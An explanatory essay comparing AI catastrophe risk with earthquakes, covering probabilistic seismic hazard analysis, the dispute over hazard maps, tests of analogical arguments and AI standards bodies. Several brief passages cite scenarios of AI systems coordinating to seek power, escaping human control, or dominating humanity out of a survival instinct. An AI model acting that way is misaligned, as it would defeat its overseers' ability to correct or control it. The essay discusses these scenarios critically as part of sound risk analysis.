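# Comparing AI with earthquakes and other natural hazards in risk assessment and technical standards

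## How the risk of an earthquake is assessed

A risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, so that somebody can decide what to do about it. Engineers and scientists developed much of the practice by studying things that do not make choices, such as geological faults, rivers and valves that wear out. Companies and governments now assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as well, and many of their terms come from that older work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), for instance, takes the equation that disaster planners use for floods and earthquakes, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, and applies it to AI systems that might one day cause a catastrophe. It is much less clear whether the method suits AI as well as the terms do, because people build AI, sell it and misuse it on purpose, which they do not do with geological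 faults.

Earthquakes illustrate the method well because every step is explicit and specialists have argued over most of them. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) describes the analysis of natural-hazard risk as reasonably mature because it rests on historical data and physics. That maturity does not extend to predicting when an earthquake will strike. *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it* (Stein, Geller and Liu, 2012) recounts a failed forecast near Parkfield, California, where magnitude 6 earthquakes had occurred about every 22 years, most recently in 1966. In 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS) launched an official experiment based on the forecast that the next would come before 1993. It came in 2004, with no detectable warning. Seismologists have since largely given up predicting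 when an earthquake will strike and instead estimate how often earthquakes occur.

### One building near a fault

Suppose a four-storey brick apartment block stands fifteen kilometres from a fault that can slip. The fault is the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. It is a natural hazard because its source is a physical process that nobody chose. Exposure means the people and things the hazard could reach, here the block and its sixty tenants. Vulnerability is how badly they would fare if the hazard struck. This block would fare badly because its brickwork is old and has no steel in it. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be.

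A landlord can reduce exposure by moving half the tenants elsewhere and reduce vulnerability by adding steel bracing, but can't change the hazard from the fault. Two places with identical faults can also differ in risk because their exposure or vulnerability differs. USGS's *Introduction to the National Seismic Hazard Maps* contrasts faults under populated parts of California with faults in remote areas where there is little to damage.

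The United Nations uses nearly the same definitions. In *Understanding disaster risk*, a page on the UN's disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, a hazard can be a natural process or a human activity, so the term does not exclude technology. The official definition in *Disaster risk*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), adds capacity, which roughly means the ability to cope. These definitions do not produce a number. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that the multiplication sign in their equation "merely indicates interaction", but engineers do multiply when they assess earthquake risk.

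### From old earthquakes to a hazard curve

The standard method is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, or PSHA. Cornell (1968) introduced it in *Engineering Seismic Risk Analysis* because he objected to seismologists giving engineers a single figure that nobody had clearly defined, such as the "maximum credible" intensity of shaking. An engineer weighing the cost of a stronger building against the risk of losing it needs a curve that shows how quickly the risk falls as the design gets stronger.

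An assessment starts with a catalogue of past earthquakes, with their dates, places and magnitudes. The catalogue covers a short period. Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, date the first instrumental catalogues to about 1900 and the reliable ones to about 1960. Written records go back some 2,000 years in Italy, China and Japan, but have gaps of unknown size. In a few places, geologists can dig into an exposed fault and date older ruptures. Analysts then usually remove the aftershocks, because the standard formulas treat each earthquake as independent of the one before.

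Next comes a rate for each magnitude. Here analysts lean on the Gutenberg–Richter law,

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where N is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude M or more, a reflects how active the region is, and b fixes how fast the numbers drop with size. Typically b is close to 1, so each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. The law allows an analyst with a record full of fives and sixes to estimate how often an eight occurs. It is an extrapolation, and its far end is the weak part: the straight line has to bend somewhere, since otherwise the total energy of all earthquakes would be infinite, and the catalogue of very large events is too thin to fix where it bends in a given region.

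Cornell's example was a site in Turkey, 40 kilometres from a fault system that was 650 kilometres long and had an earthquake record covering 1,953 years. The relation he assumed between magnitude and frequency implies about 195 earthquakes above magnitude 5 somewhere along the system in that time, or one a decade.

A magnitude describes the earthquake at its source, and a building responds only to the shaking that arrives. So the analyst needs a rule for how shaking fades with distance. Cornell measured shaking on the Modified Mercalli scale, which grades it by its effects on people and buildings, and used

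intensity = 8.16 + 1.45 M − 2.46 ln R,

with R the distance in kilometres from the point where the rupture starts. A magnitude 7 earthquake at the nearest point of the fault gives an intensity of about 9 at his site; the same earthquake 100 kilometres off gives about 7. (The constants came from California, for want of better ones.) Current practice usually works with peak ground acceleration instead. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, give the general form of the modern rule, which includes a term for scatter: two earthquakes of the same size at the same distance do not shake a site equally hard.

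The analyst first chooses a level of shaking, such as a tenth of the acceleration of gravity. For every combination of source, magnitude and distance that could affect the site, the analyst multiplies the yearly rate of such earthquakes by the probability that one would shake the site harder than that level. Adding up the results gives the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds the level. Repeating this for other levels produces the hazard curve, a graph of how often per year shaking at the site exceeds each level. The curve slopes down because stronger shaking is rarer. For the Turkish site, Cornell calculated that an intensity of about 6.4 recurs every 100 years on average, and one of about 8.7 every 1,000 years. Designing for an intensity 0.7 higher there halves the rate at which shaking exceeds the design level.

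To make a hazard map, mapmakers calculate a hazard curve for each point on a grid, read off the shaking at one chosen probability and draw contours through the results, as the archived USGS page *Earthquake Hazards 101* explains. American building codes and insurers' models start from such maps, according to USGS's *National Seismic Hazard Maps*.

Seismologists often use "hazard" to mean the probability that shaking will exceed a given level, rather than the fault that causes it. Cornell called much the same quantity "seismic risk", although his calculation covers only ground motion and not damage to buildings.

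### What a 475-year return period means

A rate per year is awkward for someone deciding about a house that will stand for fifty. The conversion is

chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × years).

The return period is one divided by the rate. Shaking with a return period of 475 years has a rate of 1/475, or about 0.0021 a year. Over 50 years, the rate times the number of years is 0.105, so the chance of no event is exp(−0.105), or 0.90, and the chance of at least one is 10%. The 475-year figure comes from choosing a probability of 10% in 50 years and calculating the return period. Choosing 2% in 50 years gives 2,475 years. Because a return period is an average, shaking with a 475-year return period can occur twice in a decade, and the chance that any particular stretch of 475 years contains at least one such event is only about 63%.

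The choice of return period can change which regions appear most hazardous. The 1982 USGS national map showed the level of shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and it put the hazard around New Madrid, in the central United States, at about a third of that along the San Andreas fault. The 1996 map used a 2% chance and showed a higher hazard at New Madrid than in California. Stein and colleagues attribute the change largely to the new definition. Choosing a return period means deciding how much to spend on safety, and they treat it as a political and economic choice as much as a scientific one.

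The formula also assumes that the rate of earthquakes is stationary, meaning constant over time, and that an earthquake yesterday makes one tomorrow neither more nor less likely. Cornell knew this was doubtful. Strain builds up along a fault and an earthquake releases it, which suggests that a fault should be quiet for a while after a big rupture. He kept the simple version because the data on major earthquakes did not clearly contradict it and because in many regions nobody could estimate more than an average rate. Some mappers now use models in which the probability rises with the time since the last event. These models need more parameters, and the records are rarely long enough to estimate them. At Pallett Creek on the San Andreas, geologists found nine intervals between large earthquakes, averaging 132 years with a standard deviation of 105. Even with that unusually good record, one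 team's estimates of the chance of another such earthquake within about thirty years ranged from 7% to 51%.

### From shaking to collapse

The hazard curve covers only the shaking of the ground at a site. To assess the risk to a structure there, engineers also need its fragility, the probability that it fails at a given strength of shaking. They estimate fragility from damage in past earthquakes and from the mechanics of the structure. It varies widely. At the same intensity, weak masonry collapses far more often than reinforced concrete designed for earthquakes.

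The last step is to multiply and add. Here is an invented example for the brick block that divides the full range of shaking into three bands. "After strengthening" means engineers have braced the building to halve its chance of collapse in both strong and extreme shaking.

| Shaking | Events per year | Chance of collapse | Collapses per year | Collapses per year after strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
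| Light | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Strong | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |
| Extreme | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| All | | | 0.000142 | 0.000072 |

The block as it stands has a rate of 0.000142 collapses a year. The formula converts this to about a 0.7% chance of collapse in 50 years, and some building codes now set a target for this kind of figure. To estimate expected deaths per year, the analyst would multiply the collapse rate by the number of people likely to be inside (the exposure) and by the share of them a collapse would kill.

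About 70% of the risk comes from extreme shaking, which occurs once in 2,500 years. Light shaking is fifty times as common but contributes almost nothing. The risk estimate therefore depends most on the rate of extreme shaking, for which the earthquake catalogue has the least evidence, as is typical of rare disasters.

Strengthening the building roughly halves the risk, to about 0.36% in 50 years. The second column of the table stays the same because steel in a wall does not affect how often the fault slips. The calculation depends on this independence, which lets a seismologist work out the rates without considering the building, an engineer work out the fragility without considering the fault, and a third person multiply the two. If the hazard were instead an attacker who looks at the defences before choosing a target, the rates might shift as soon as the building was strengthened.

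The National Research Council notes that earthquake policy has focused on reducing vulnerability and helping places recover, because nobody can reduce the shaking or say when it will come. USGS's *Hazard and Risk* repeats the profession's saying that "Earthquakes don't kill people, buildings do".

### The dispute over hazard maps

Seismologists disagree about how far to trust these assessments. Positions hardened after the magnitude 9 earthquake off Tohoku, Japan, on 11 March 2011, whose tsunami went over ten-metre sea walls. More than 19,000 people died. The government's mappers had divided the offshore trench into segments and assumed that the segments would not break together, so no earthquake there would be much larger than magnitude 8. In 2011, five segments broke together. According to Stein and colleagues, the 2010 national map gave the area less than a 0.1% chance of shaking that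 strong in the next 30 years, and it occurred within two years.

Stein and colleagues list other failures of hazard maps. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed more than 80,000 people, occurred on a fault that mappers had rated as low hazard because it had been quiet. The 2010 Haiti earthquake was similar. In Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2011, the ground shook much harder than the map had predicted for the next 10,000 years. A map that gives an event a probability of 0.1% has not ruled it out, so a defender can always call these failures bad luck. Stein and colleagues accept this logic but doubt that it can explain so many cases. They cite a comparison of large earthquakes after 1999 with that year's global hazard map, in which the shaking was often much stronger than predicted. They concede that the comparison is unfair to the map because it includes only places where a large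 earthquake happened.

They ask only that mapmakers publish their uncertainties and test their maps against simple alternatives, such as a map that spreads the hazard evenly over a region. Mulargia and colleagues, who also include Geller, want PSHA abandoned. Besides pointing to the failed maps, they make two arguments of principle. The first is that earthquakes cluster in time and space, which contradicts the memoryless model, and that removing the aftershocks to make the data fit discards the best-established fact about earthquakes. The second is that a frequency is not a probability. To turn a record of four large earthquakes in a thousand years into a chance of another next year, one has to assume that something like a dice roll generates earthquakes, and they find no physical basis for that. They quote Roger Musson, a prominent defender of the method, who compares it to simulating the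 same year many thousands of times and counting how often strong shaking occurs. They answer that this is circular, because the simulation contains whatever rates the modeller put into it.

In *Have recent earthquakes exposed flaws in or misunderstandings of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis?*, Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) respond to a 2011 opinion piece by Stein, Geller and Liu. That piece repeated Geller's observation that, since 1979, the earthquakes that killed ten or more people in Japan had struck places with a relatively low probability on the hazard map, and his conclusion that the map and its methods "are flawed and should be discarded". Hanks and colleagues reply that the critics confuse where earthquakes occur with the calculation of ground motion at a site. This reply has some merit, because a hazard map estimates shaking, while the number of deadly earthquakes also depends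 on who lived nearby and in what kind of house. But it does not account for the cases in which instruments recorded far more shaking than the map allowed for.

Another reply concerns the "characteristic earthquake" model, in which a fault segment breaks repeatedly in much the same way. Mulargia and colleagues treat it as one of the two pillars of PSHA and regard it as refuted. *Comments on ‘Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?’* (2018) responds that a study they had singled out for criticism set out to see whether reasonable assessments are possible without that model. Most practitioners still use PSHA. The Global Earthquake Model foundation, which supports hazard modelling worldwide, calls it a practical framework "with a sound theoretical basis" in *Probabilisitic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2016).

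Earthquake records will not soon be long enough to show whether a hazard estimate is right. Stein and colleagues simulated earthquakes scattered evenly along Canada's east coast and found that the even pattern would appear only after roughly 8,000 to 11,000 years of records. Any shorter record contains false clusters and gaps. Renault (2017), writing in *Robustness and Stability of PSHA Results* as managing director of the Swiss nuclear industry's body swissnuclear, says the scientific community accepts that testing the results of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) against data is "very difficult, if not impossible". Instead of testing the results, analysts combine several competing models in a logic tree. Experts weight each model by how far they believe it, and the published curve is the weighted average. Mulargia and colleagues doubt that averaging opinions about a poorly understood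 process produces knowledge. Zanetti and colleagues worry that the result may be no one's model, with no individual expert answerable for it.

The problem is in the inputs for the largest earthquakes, and on those the critics have the stronger argument. The arithmetic does not seem to be at fault. Stein and colleagues note that any map that assumed a magnitude 9 earthquake could not happen at Tohoku would have failed, whichever method its makers used.

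How much an error in the estimated hazard matters depends on the decision. Suppose that the true rate of extreme shaking in the invented example is 0.004 a year, ten times the estimate of 0.0004. The chance that the brick block collapses in 50 years is then about 5%, not 0.7%. Bracing lowers it to about 2.6%, so it still roughly halves the risk. This is a good reason to start from the vulnerability of individual buildings, as Mulargia and colleagues recommend after rejecting the hazard curve. But the owner needs an estimate of how often extreme shaking occurs to decide whether the bracing is worth its price. Similarly, the best height for a sea wall is the one that minimizes construction costs plus expected losses, and nobody can calculate those losses without estimating how often large waves come.

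## Who compares AI with natural hazards, and how to test an analogy

The calculation for the brick apartment block works because bracing a wall does not change how often a fault slips, and because old ruptures leave traces that geologists can date and count. People who compare AI with a natural hazard seldom say which of these facts they think has an equivalent for AI, and they draw quite different conclusions from the comparison.

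### People who make the comparison

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to report on threats to human civilization every ten years. The examples of such threats in the US Code include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The text does not mention AI, although Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, writes that Congress asked for AI to be covered. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency named AI when they commissioned the first report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024).

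The law calls for separate estimates of how likely each threat is and how bad it would be, where such estimates are "reasonably feasible and credible". The department must coordinate with the director of the US Geological Survey and the head of NASA as well as with security officials. This comparison requires only that AI and volcanoes each have a likelihood and consequences that an official with one budget might want to weigh against each other, not that they be alike.

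On social media the comparison is looser. In April 2023 the software developer Mckay Wrigley complained that people could not grasp exponential growth in AI and that it was "going to hit them like an asteroid". Elon Musk replied that he had seen this coming for years and had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to encourage AI regulation, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*. Two months later, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) credited the phrase to Musk. The comparison is about the surprise and the size of the impact. It can't extend much further, because Musk's remedy was regulation, which can't be applied to an asteroid.

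Some people do use past disasters as evidence. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* combines Wikipedia's lists of major wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters to find which events killed the largest share of the people then alive. It connects AI to several of these causes because an AI system can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and groups of AI systems might coordinate and seek power, as armies do. Natural disasters are only part of its data, and it compares AI mostly to pathogens and organized groups of people.

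Natural hazards also differ a good deal from one another. Pielke sorts catastrophes into familiar ones, such as earthquakes and typhoons; emergent ones, such as financial meltdowns and epidemics, which arise from a complex and connected world; and extraordinary ones, such as an asteroid impact, for which people are wholly unprepared. Comparing AI to an earthquake therefore suggests that we have long experience and good statistics, which a comparison to an asteroid impact does not. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, instead divides threats by origin into exogenous ones, such as asteroids, which come from outside human affairs, and anthropogenic ones, such as wars, which people cause. AI is anthropogenic under this division.

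### An argument that leaves agency out

One version of the comparison deliberately leaves out agency. Anyone who warns newcomers that an AI system might kill everybody soon has to explain why it would want to, and the conversation turns to malice and killer robots. Some people who think the danger is high therefore present AI as a natural disaster, which can kill without wanting anything.

1. Among all possible texts there is one that correctly explains how to kill every human being.
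2. That text would be dangerous no matter who or what produced it, because a single malicious or foolish reader would be enough.
3. The more intelligent a system is, the better it is at picking out, from all possible texts, the ones that would achieve a given result.
4. So a system intelligent enough to find the text is as dangerous as a printed copy.
5. Even a 1% chance that such a system is hostile to people amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War.
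6. So whoever wants to build the system must first show that it is safe.

The opening premise is trivially true, because a library of every possible sequence of letters contains a correct plan for anything that can be done, along with vastly more plans that look correct and fail. Whether any plan for extinction would work for a real reader depends on biology, weapons and how other people would respond, not on the library's size. Picking out the right plan is harder still. A system needs facts about infection to tell a lethal virus from a harmless one that differs by a few letters of genetic code, and some of those facts may come only from experiments. The argument also rests on the assumptions that the search is nearly instant and that nobody can interrupt it.

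The weakest step is the inference that a system able to find the text is as dangerous as a copy of it. Anyone can pick up a printed copy, but a system that could write the text has not yet written it. A person has to ask for it or the system has to start on its own, and then somebody or something has to carry out the instructions. Whether all that happens depends on the users, the developer's safeguards and what the system is disposed to do. The 1% figure covers these matters. It stands for the chance that the system has bad aims, so the argument still depends on why an AI would do harm, though a newcomer is less likely to notice this when it is expressed as a probability. The argument gives no way to estimate that probability. The calculation for an earthquake needs no such figure, because a fault does damage without a reader or a user.

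The conclusion has a problem too. We would lose nothing by burning a manual for extinction, but giving up a system that could find that manual also means giving up whatever cures for disease it could find, as people who make this argument accept. Getting from "dangerous" to "stop" requires a further premise about how to weigh those benefits, or about who should carry the burden of proof when the loss would be total.

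Part of the comparison holds, because people can have good reason to take precautions against a capability before they know what its owner intends. A laboratory that stores smallpox locks the freezer without first deciding whether its staff are malicious. But the stored sample is a poor example of a natural disaster. The virus, like a geological fault, has no intentions, but people put it in the freezer and could destroy it.

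### Whether the hazard is AI or the virus

A critic can also use the disaster planners' equation. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) tries to fill in its terms, hazard, exposure and vulnerability, for the claim in his title. He builds software for modelling systems of many interacting agents, and he supports regulating AI.

Benthall has no trouble defining the exposure, which is everybody alive plus all the human life that would otherwise have followed. He finds the hazard much harder to identify, because "AI" is too vague to be one. He considers a narrower candidate from the writer Cal Newport, an agent built on a large language model (a system trained to predict text) that works unsupervised for long stretches with dangerous equipment. That doesn't satisfy him either, because he then asks how the people would die. In one popular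 scenario, AI makes it cheap to design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall says the hazard in that case is the virus. If AI agents set off nuclear weapons, the direct hazard is the weapons.

He grants that AI could make either event more likely. But he objects that the scenario depends on scientific facts outside AI, such as whether a virus of that kind is possible, and that as far as he knows, AI safety researchers have not established them. He adds that if such a virus is feasible, somebody may well invent it without AI, only later. He therefore argues that people who take the danger seriously should demand stronger public health institutions and liability rules that cover everyone who might make a dangerous virus, whether or not they use AI.

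Identifying what directly kills people is useful, but AI may still be the right thing to assess even when it is not the direct cause. When an earthquake struck off Tohoku in 2011, the tsunami killed far more people than the shaking did, so by Benthall's reasoning the tsunami was the direct hazard. People who assess tsunami risk nevertheless study the faults under the sea, because the rate of great undersea earthquakes largely determines the rate of great tsunamis.

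The case for assessing a cause is stronger when it contributes to several hazards. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war and a crippling cyberattack have yearly rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and that AI raises each by half. The total increase is 0.0035 a year, which is more than the original rates of the pandemic and the war combined. Three specialists, one for each hazard, could correct their own estimates, and the equation would still give the right answer for each. But none of them would be well placed to judge a measure that lowers all three rates by acting on AI. Their errors would also be correlated, since a specialist who overestimates what AI adds to one hazard has probably overestimated what it adds to the others.

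People who advise governments on these threats describe AI in much this way. Willis and colleagues, whose study covers the main natural and human-made catastrophes, list "amplifies existing catastrophic risks" as a consequence of AI. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book for US policymakers, names cyberattacks, synthetic media and the spread of chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons among the existing risks that AI makes worse. How much worse AI makes them is a separate question, and Benthall seems right to demand evidence on it from virologists and weapons experts.

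His point about timing is weaker than it looks. By the formula for return periods, a rate of 0.001 a year gives a 1% chance of at least one event in ten years, and a rate of 0.005 gives about 5%. At the lower rate, people are more likely to have that decade to develop vaccines and detection systems. But his advice about public health holds however the virus arises, because it reduces a population's vulnerability without requiring anyone to agree on the rate, as steel bracing does for the brick block.

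Benthall treats separately the warning of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, that a more intelligent system might come to dominate humanity out of an instinct for its own survival. In that scenario AI itself is the hazard, so Benthall does not apply the "virus, not AI" objection and asks instead how vulnerable humanity is. He considers humanity diverse and resilient, and he wants research on past attempts at domination, on whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and components to such systems, and on who would pay to run them. These are reasonable questions about how bad the hazard would be, but they do not show that somebody has misnamed it.

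Analysts can resolve much of the disagreement over terminology by writing down the whole chain of events. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces paths from hazard to harm for six risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and both sudden and gradual loss of control over AI. Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent. The formula hazard × exposure × vulnerability has no term for intent, and earthquake assessments don't need one.

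### How philosophers test an analogy

Philosophers have long studied arguments from analogy, mostly with examples from science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out their common form. A familiar thing, the source, resembles a less familiar thing, the target, in certain known ways. The source has some further feature, so the target probably or plausibly has it too. For example, Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was not unreasonable to think other planets might be inhabited, because they orbit the sun, rotate and in some cases have moons, as the Earth does.

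John Maynard Keynes introduced the usual terms for testing an analogy in 1921. The positive analogy is the known similarities, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unknown for the target. With earthquakes as the source and AI as the target, the positive analogy includes the possibility of severe harm to people who had no say in the matter. The negative analogy includes the fact that companies make and sell AI. The neutral analogy includes whether there would be a usable warning before an AI catastrophe, which nobody knows.

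The strength of an analogy can't be measured by counting similarities and subtracting differences, because many similarities are irrelevant. One of the encyclopedia's examples compares swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect line segments of equal length to do so.

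Mary Hesse proposed stricter requirements in 1966. The source and target must share observable properties, and in the source those properties must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. There must also be no known difference between the two in an essential property. Physicists once made good progress by treating heat as a fluid. On Hesse's account, that analogy ended when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

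According to the encyclopedia, each requirement is based on a sound idea but is too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He suggested that lightning might also be drawn to pointed rods, as the fluid is. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. People also can't tell which differences are essential until they know what the analogy is for.

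Paul Bartha's account, published in 2010, starts from that last point. He requires the reasoning that supports the conclusion in the source to show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. He then asks whether the same connection could hold in the target, and in particular whether the target lacks anything the reasoning relied on. For example, a square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so someone might guess that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To judge the guess, Bartha would have them go through the proof about rectangles line by line and check whether each assumption has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than consider how much boxes resemble rectangles overall.

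The same comparison can therefore support one conclusion but not another. The strength of the conclusion also matters. An analogy can show that an idea deserves investigation without making it probable. Franklin, for example, ended his list by asking for an experiment. Susan Stebbing thought Reid's argument about the planets acceptable because his conclusion was modest, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

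### Two conclusions about AI

People commonly draw two lessons from natural hazards. One is to prepare before the event, and the other is to estimate its probability from past events. The table lists facts about earthquakes that those lessons might depend on.

| Fact about earthquakes | Is it true of AI? | Does "prepare before the event" need it? | Does "read the probability off past events" need it? |
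|---|---|---|---|
| They can do severe harm | Yes, though how severe is in dispute | Yes | No |
| They may come too fast for a defence begun afterwards | Possibly | Yes | No |
| There is a record of comparable events | For some minor harms, not for catastrophes | No | Yes |
| The process behind them stays much the same | Doubtful, since developers keep changing it | No | Yes |
| Defences do not change how often they occur | Not where attackers choose their targets | No | Yes |
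| Nobody chose to create the source | No | No | No |

An owner should brace a building before an earthquake because an earthquake can kill many people, nobody can say when it will strike, and there is no time to brace the building once the shaking starts. This reasoning doesn't depend on the fault having no aims or on earthquakes occurring at a constant rate, so it also applies to AI, as long as some harms could be severe and could develop faster than people could build a defence from nothing. A hospital that keeps paper records in case an attacker disables its computers is acting on the same reasoning, and the records help whether the attacker is a person, a person using AI or an AI system acting alone.

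The analogy still supports preparing for AI risks, but it doesn't show what to prepare. The owner of the brick block knows what to buy because engineers know how shaking breaks brickwork. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about the largest AI risks. In their summary of ways to reduce each catastrophe, Willis and colleagues suggest evacuations for supervolcanoes and stockpiles of food for nuclear war. Under response and recovery for AI, they write "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

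Neither lesson depends on the last row of the table, although it looks like the most important difference. It does affect the range of choices. People who face an earthquake can only reduce exposure and vulnerability, whereas people who face a dangerous AI model might also decline to release it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought this settled the matter. Taylor quotes him as saying "you just don't build it". People might not hold back in practice, but somebody who thinks of AI as an earthquake may overlook the option.

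An analogy can misdirect people in this way without anyone stating a false conclusion. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating fork. The correct explanation was entirely different and came only with quantum mechanics. Applying the earthquake habit of working on the buildings and leaving the fault alone to AI without thought would direct money towards resilience and away from work on the companies that train the models.

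Estimating the probability from past events is much harder to justify. To the extent that this works for earthquakes, it works because the process that produced the catalogued earthquakes continues at roughly the same rate and because one magnitude 6 earthquake is much like another. Critics of hazard maps doubt even that. There is no catalogue of AI catastrophes. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that the events that could lead to human extinction are all either very improbable on the historical record or unprecedented, which leaves deep uncertainty. A catalogue of lesser AI accidents could not take the place of the missing one unless something like the Gutenberg–Richter law related the frequency of small accidents to that of large ones, and nobody has found such a law. Developers also replace their models within months, so most entries in a five-year record would describe systems that few people still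 use.

Past catastrophes can still provide evidence about AI. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* can show what sorts of event have killed large shares of humanity, and so which of AI's possible effects deserve study first. Franklin drew the same kind of conclusion, about where to look. But to estimate the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe from past events, an analyst would need a record of comparable events, a process that stays much the same and defences that do not change how often catastrophes occur.

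### Whether to use analogies at all

Some critics want people to give up most analogies about AI risk, including those with natural hazards. They argue that listeners mistake illustrations for evidence and that speakers choose analogies that suit them. For example, someone who wants to suggest that a well-trained AI system could still turn on its makers might compare it to a chimpanzee raised in a human home, which may be charming for years and then maul its owner. A comparison to a golden retriever, another animal that people raise and train, would suggest the opposite. Unless the speaker can explain why AI is more like the chimpanzee, the choice of animal only reflects what the speaker already believed.

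The objection applies to comparisons with natural hazards. A person who calls AI an asteroid has picked a natural object that is rare, lethal and has no benefits. They could as easily have picked a river. Rivers sometimes flood and drown people, but people settle beside them for water and transport, and dam and dredge them. The river fits several facts about AI better. People who want to warn about AI may choose the asteroid because comparing AI to a river doesn't sound like a warning.

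These critics accept analogies that explain a new idea or convey a picture. They would accept an analogy as evidence only if someone had searched for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and calculated how often the outcome occurred among them. Otherwise, they want direct arguments about how AI systems work and how companies train them.

One reply to critics of analogies is that nobody can avoid comparisons. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips reminds listeners of other things that run on chips, which will partly mislead them. The critics' own forecasts also rely on comparisons. Someone who expects AI to join society gradually, as a product that companies adjust to suit their customers, and calls this a simple extrapolation of current trends is drawing on experience with earlier products. A more practical reply is that most people need a concrete comparison, and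 that a speaker can guard against bias by offering two rival analogies and saying where AI falls between them.

The replies show that people can't describe AI without some comparison, but they don't answer the critics' main point, that a comparison isn't evidence. Bartha's test can help separate comparisons that only describe AI from those that support a conclusion about it. It can't be applied to "AI is like an asteroid", which doesn't say what the two have in common. "AI could do great harm before anyone has built a defence, and so could an asteroid, so in both cases the defence has to come first" states the features it relies on, and a critic can dispute them one at a time. The argument then depends very little on the asteroid, and the speaker could leave it out.

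An opposite complaint, made in 2026, is that some people reject every precedent. When a sceptic points out that earlier predictions of technological doom failed, or that new technologies usually take decades to change an economy, they always answer that AI is different. They often concede that present AI systems fit the precedents, and base their case on a future system powerful enough to overcome any obstacle. Nobody has data on that system, so no evidence can count against the claim. A further argument is that first-principles predictions of something unprecedented deserve little trust when even past events are so hard to explain. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output.

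Some arguments from precedent have a decent answer. Electricity did not automate all mental work, but there was little reason to expect that it would, while AI systems already do a good deal of such work. The precedent therefore lacks the feature that matters. This answer is acceptable because it includes both the difference and the reason it breaks the inference, whereas "AI is different" on its own includes neither.

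The same standard applies to anyone who denies that past events can reveal the probability of harm from AI. Besides saying that AI is not an earthquake, they have to argue that the record is missing, that the systems change too quickly or that attackers respond to defences, each of which could be false for a particular kind of harm. If successive models made the same kind of error in reading medical scans at a steady rate, and nobody was trying to cause it, a hospital could count past errors and expect about as many next year.

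## What AI standards mean by hazard and risk

A hospital that counts its software's errors still has to decide which of them amount to harm, and how much of that harm the software's maker should have prevented. Companies often look for answers in a technical standard, a document in which a committee sets out common terms, requirements or methods. Standards let a nut from one factory fit a bolt from another, and let two engineers mean the same thing by "risk". Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

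### Who writes the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies. They publish AI standards together, but their most influential definitions of hazard and risk are older. These definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which is written for people who draft standards on any kind of product. ISO's committee on consumer policy and IEC's advisory committee on safety wrote it, and three quarters of the national bodies that voted had to approve it. Its bibliography lists standards for lifts, machinery and medical devices, but the guide mentions neither AI nor earthquakes.

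In the European Union, a standard can have some legal force. The European Ombudsman explains that the European Commission asks a recognised organisation to write a standard in support of a particular law, and companies can then use this "harmonised" standard to show that they comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for AI. Once a harmonised standard appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

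Private committees therefore write much of the detail of a public law. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness about how the committees do this, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for companies in 2023.

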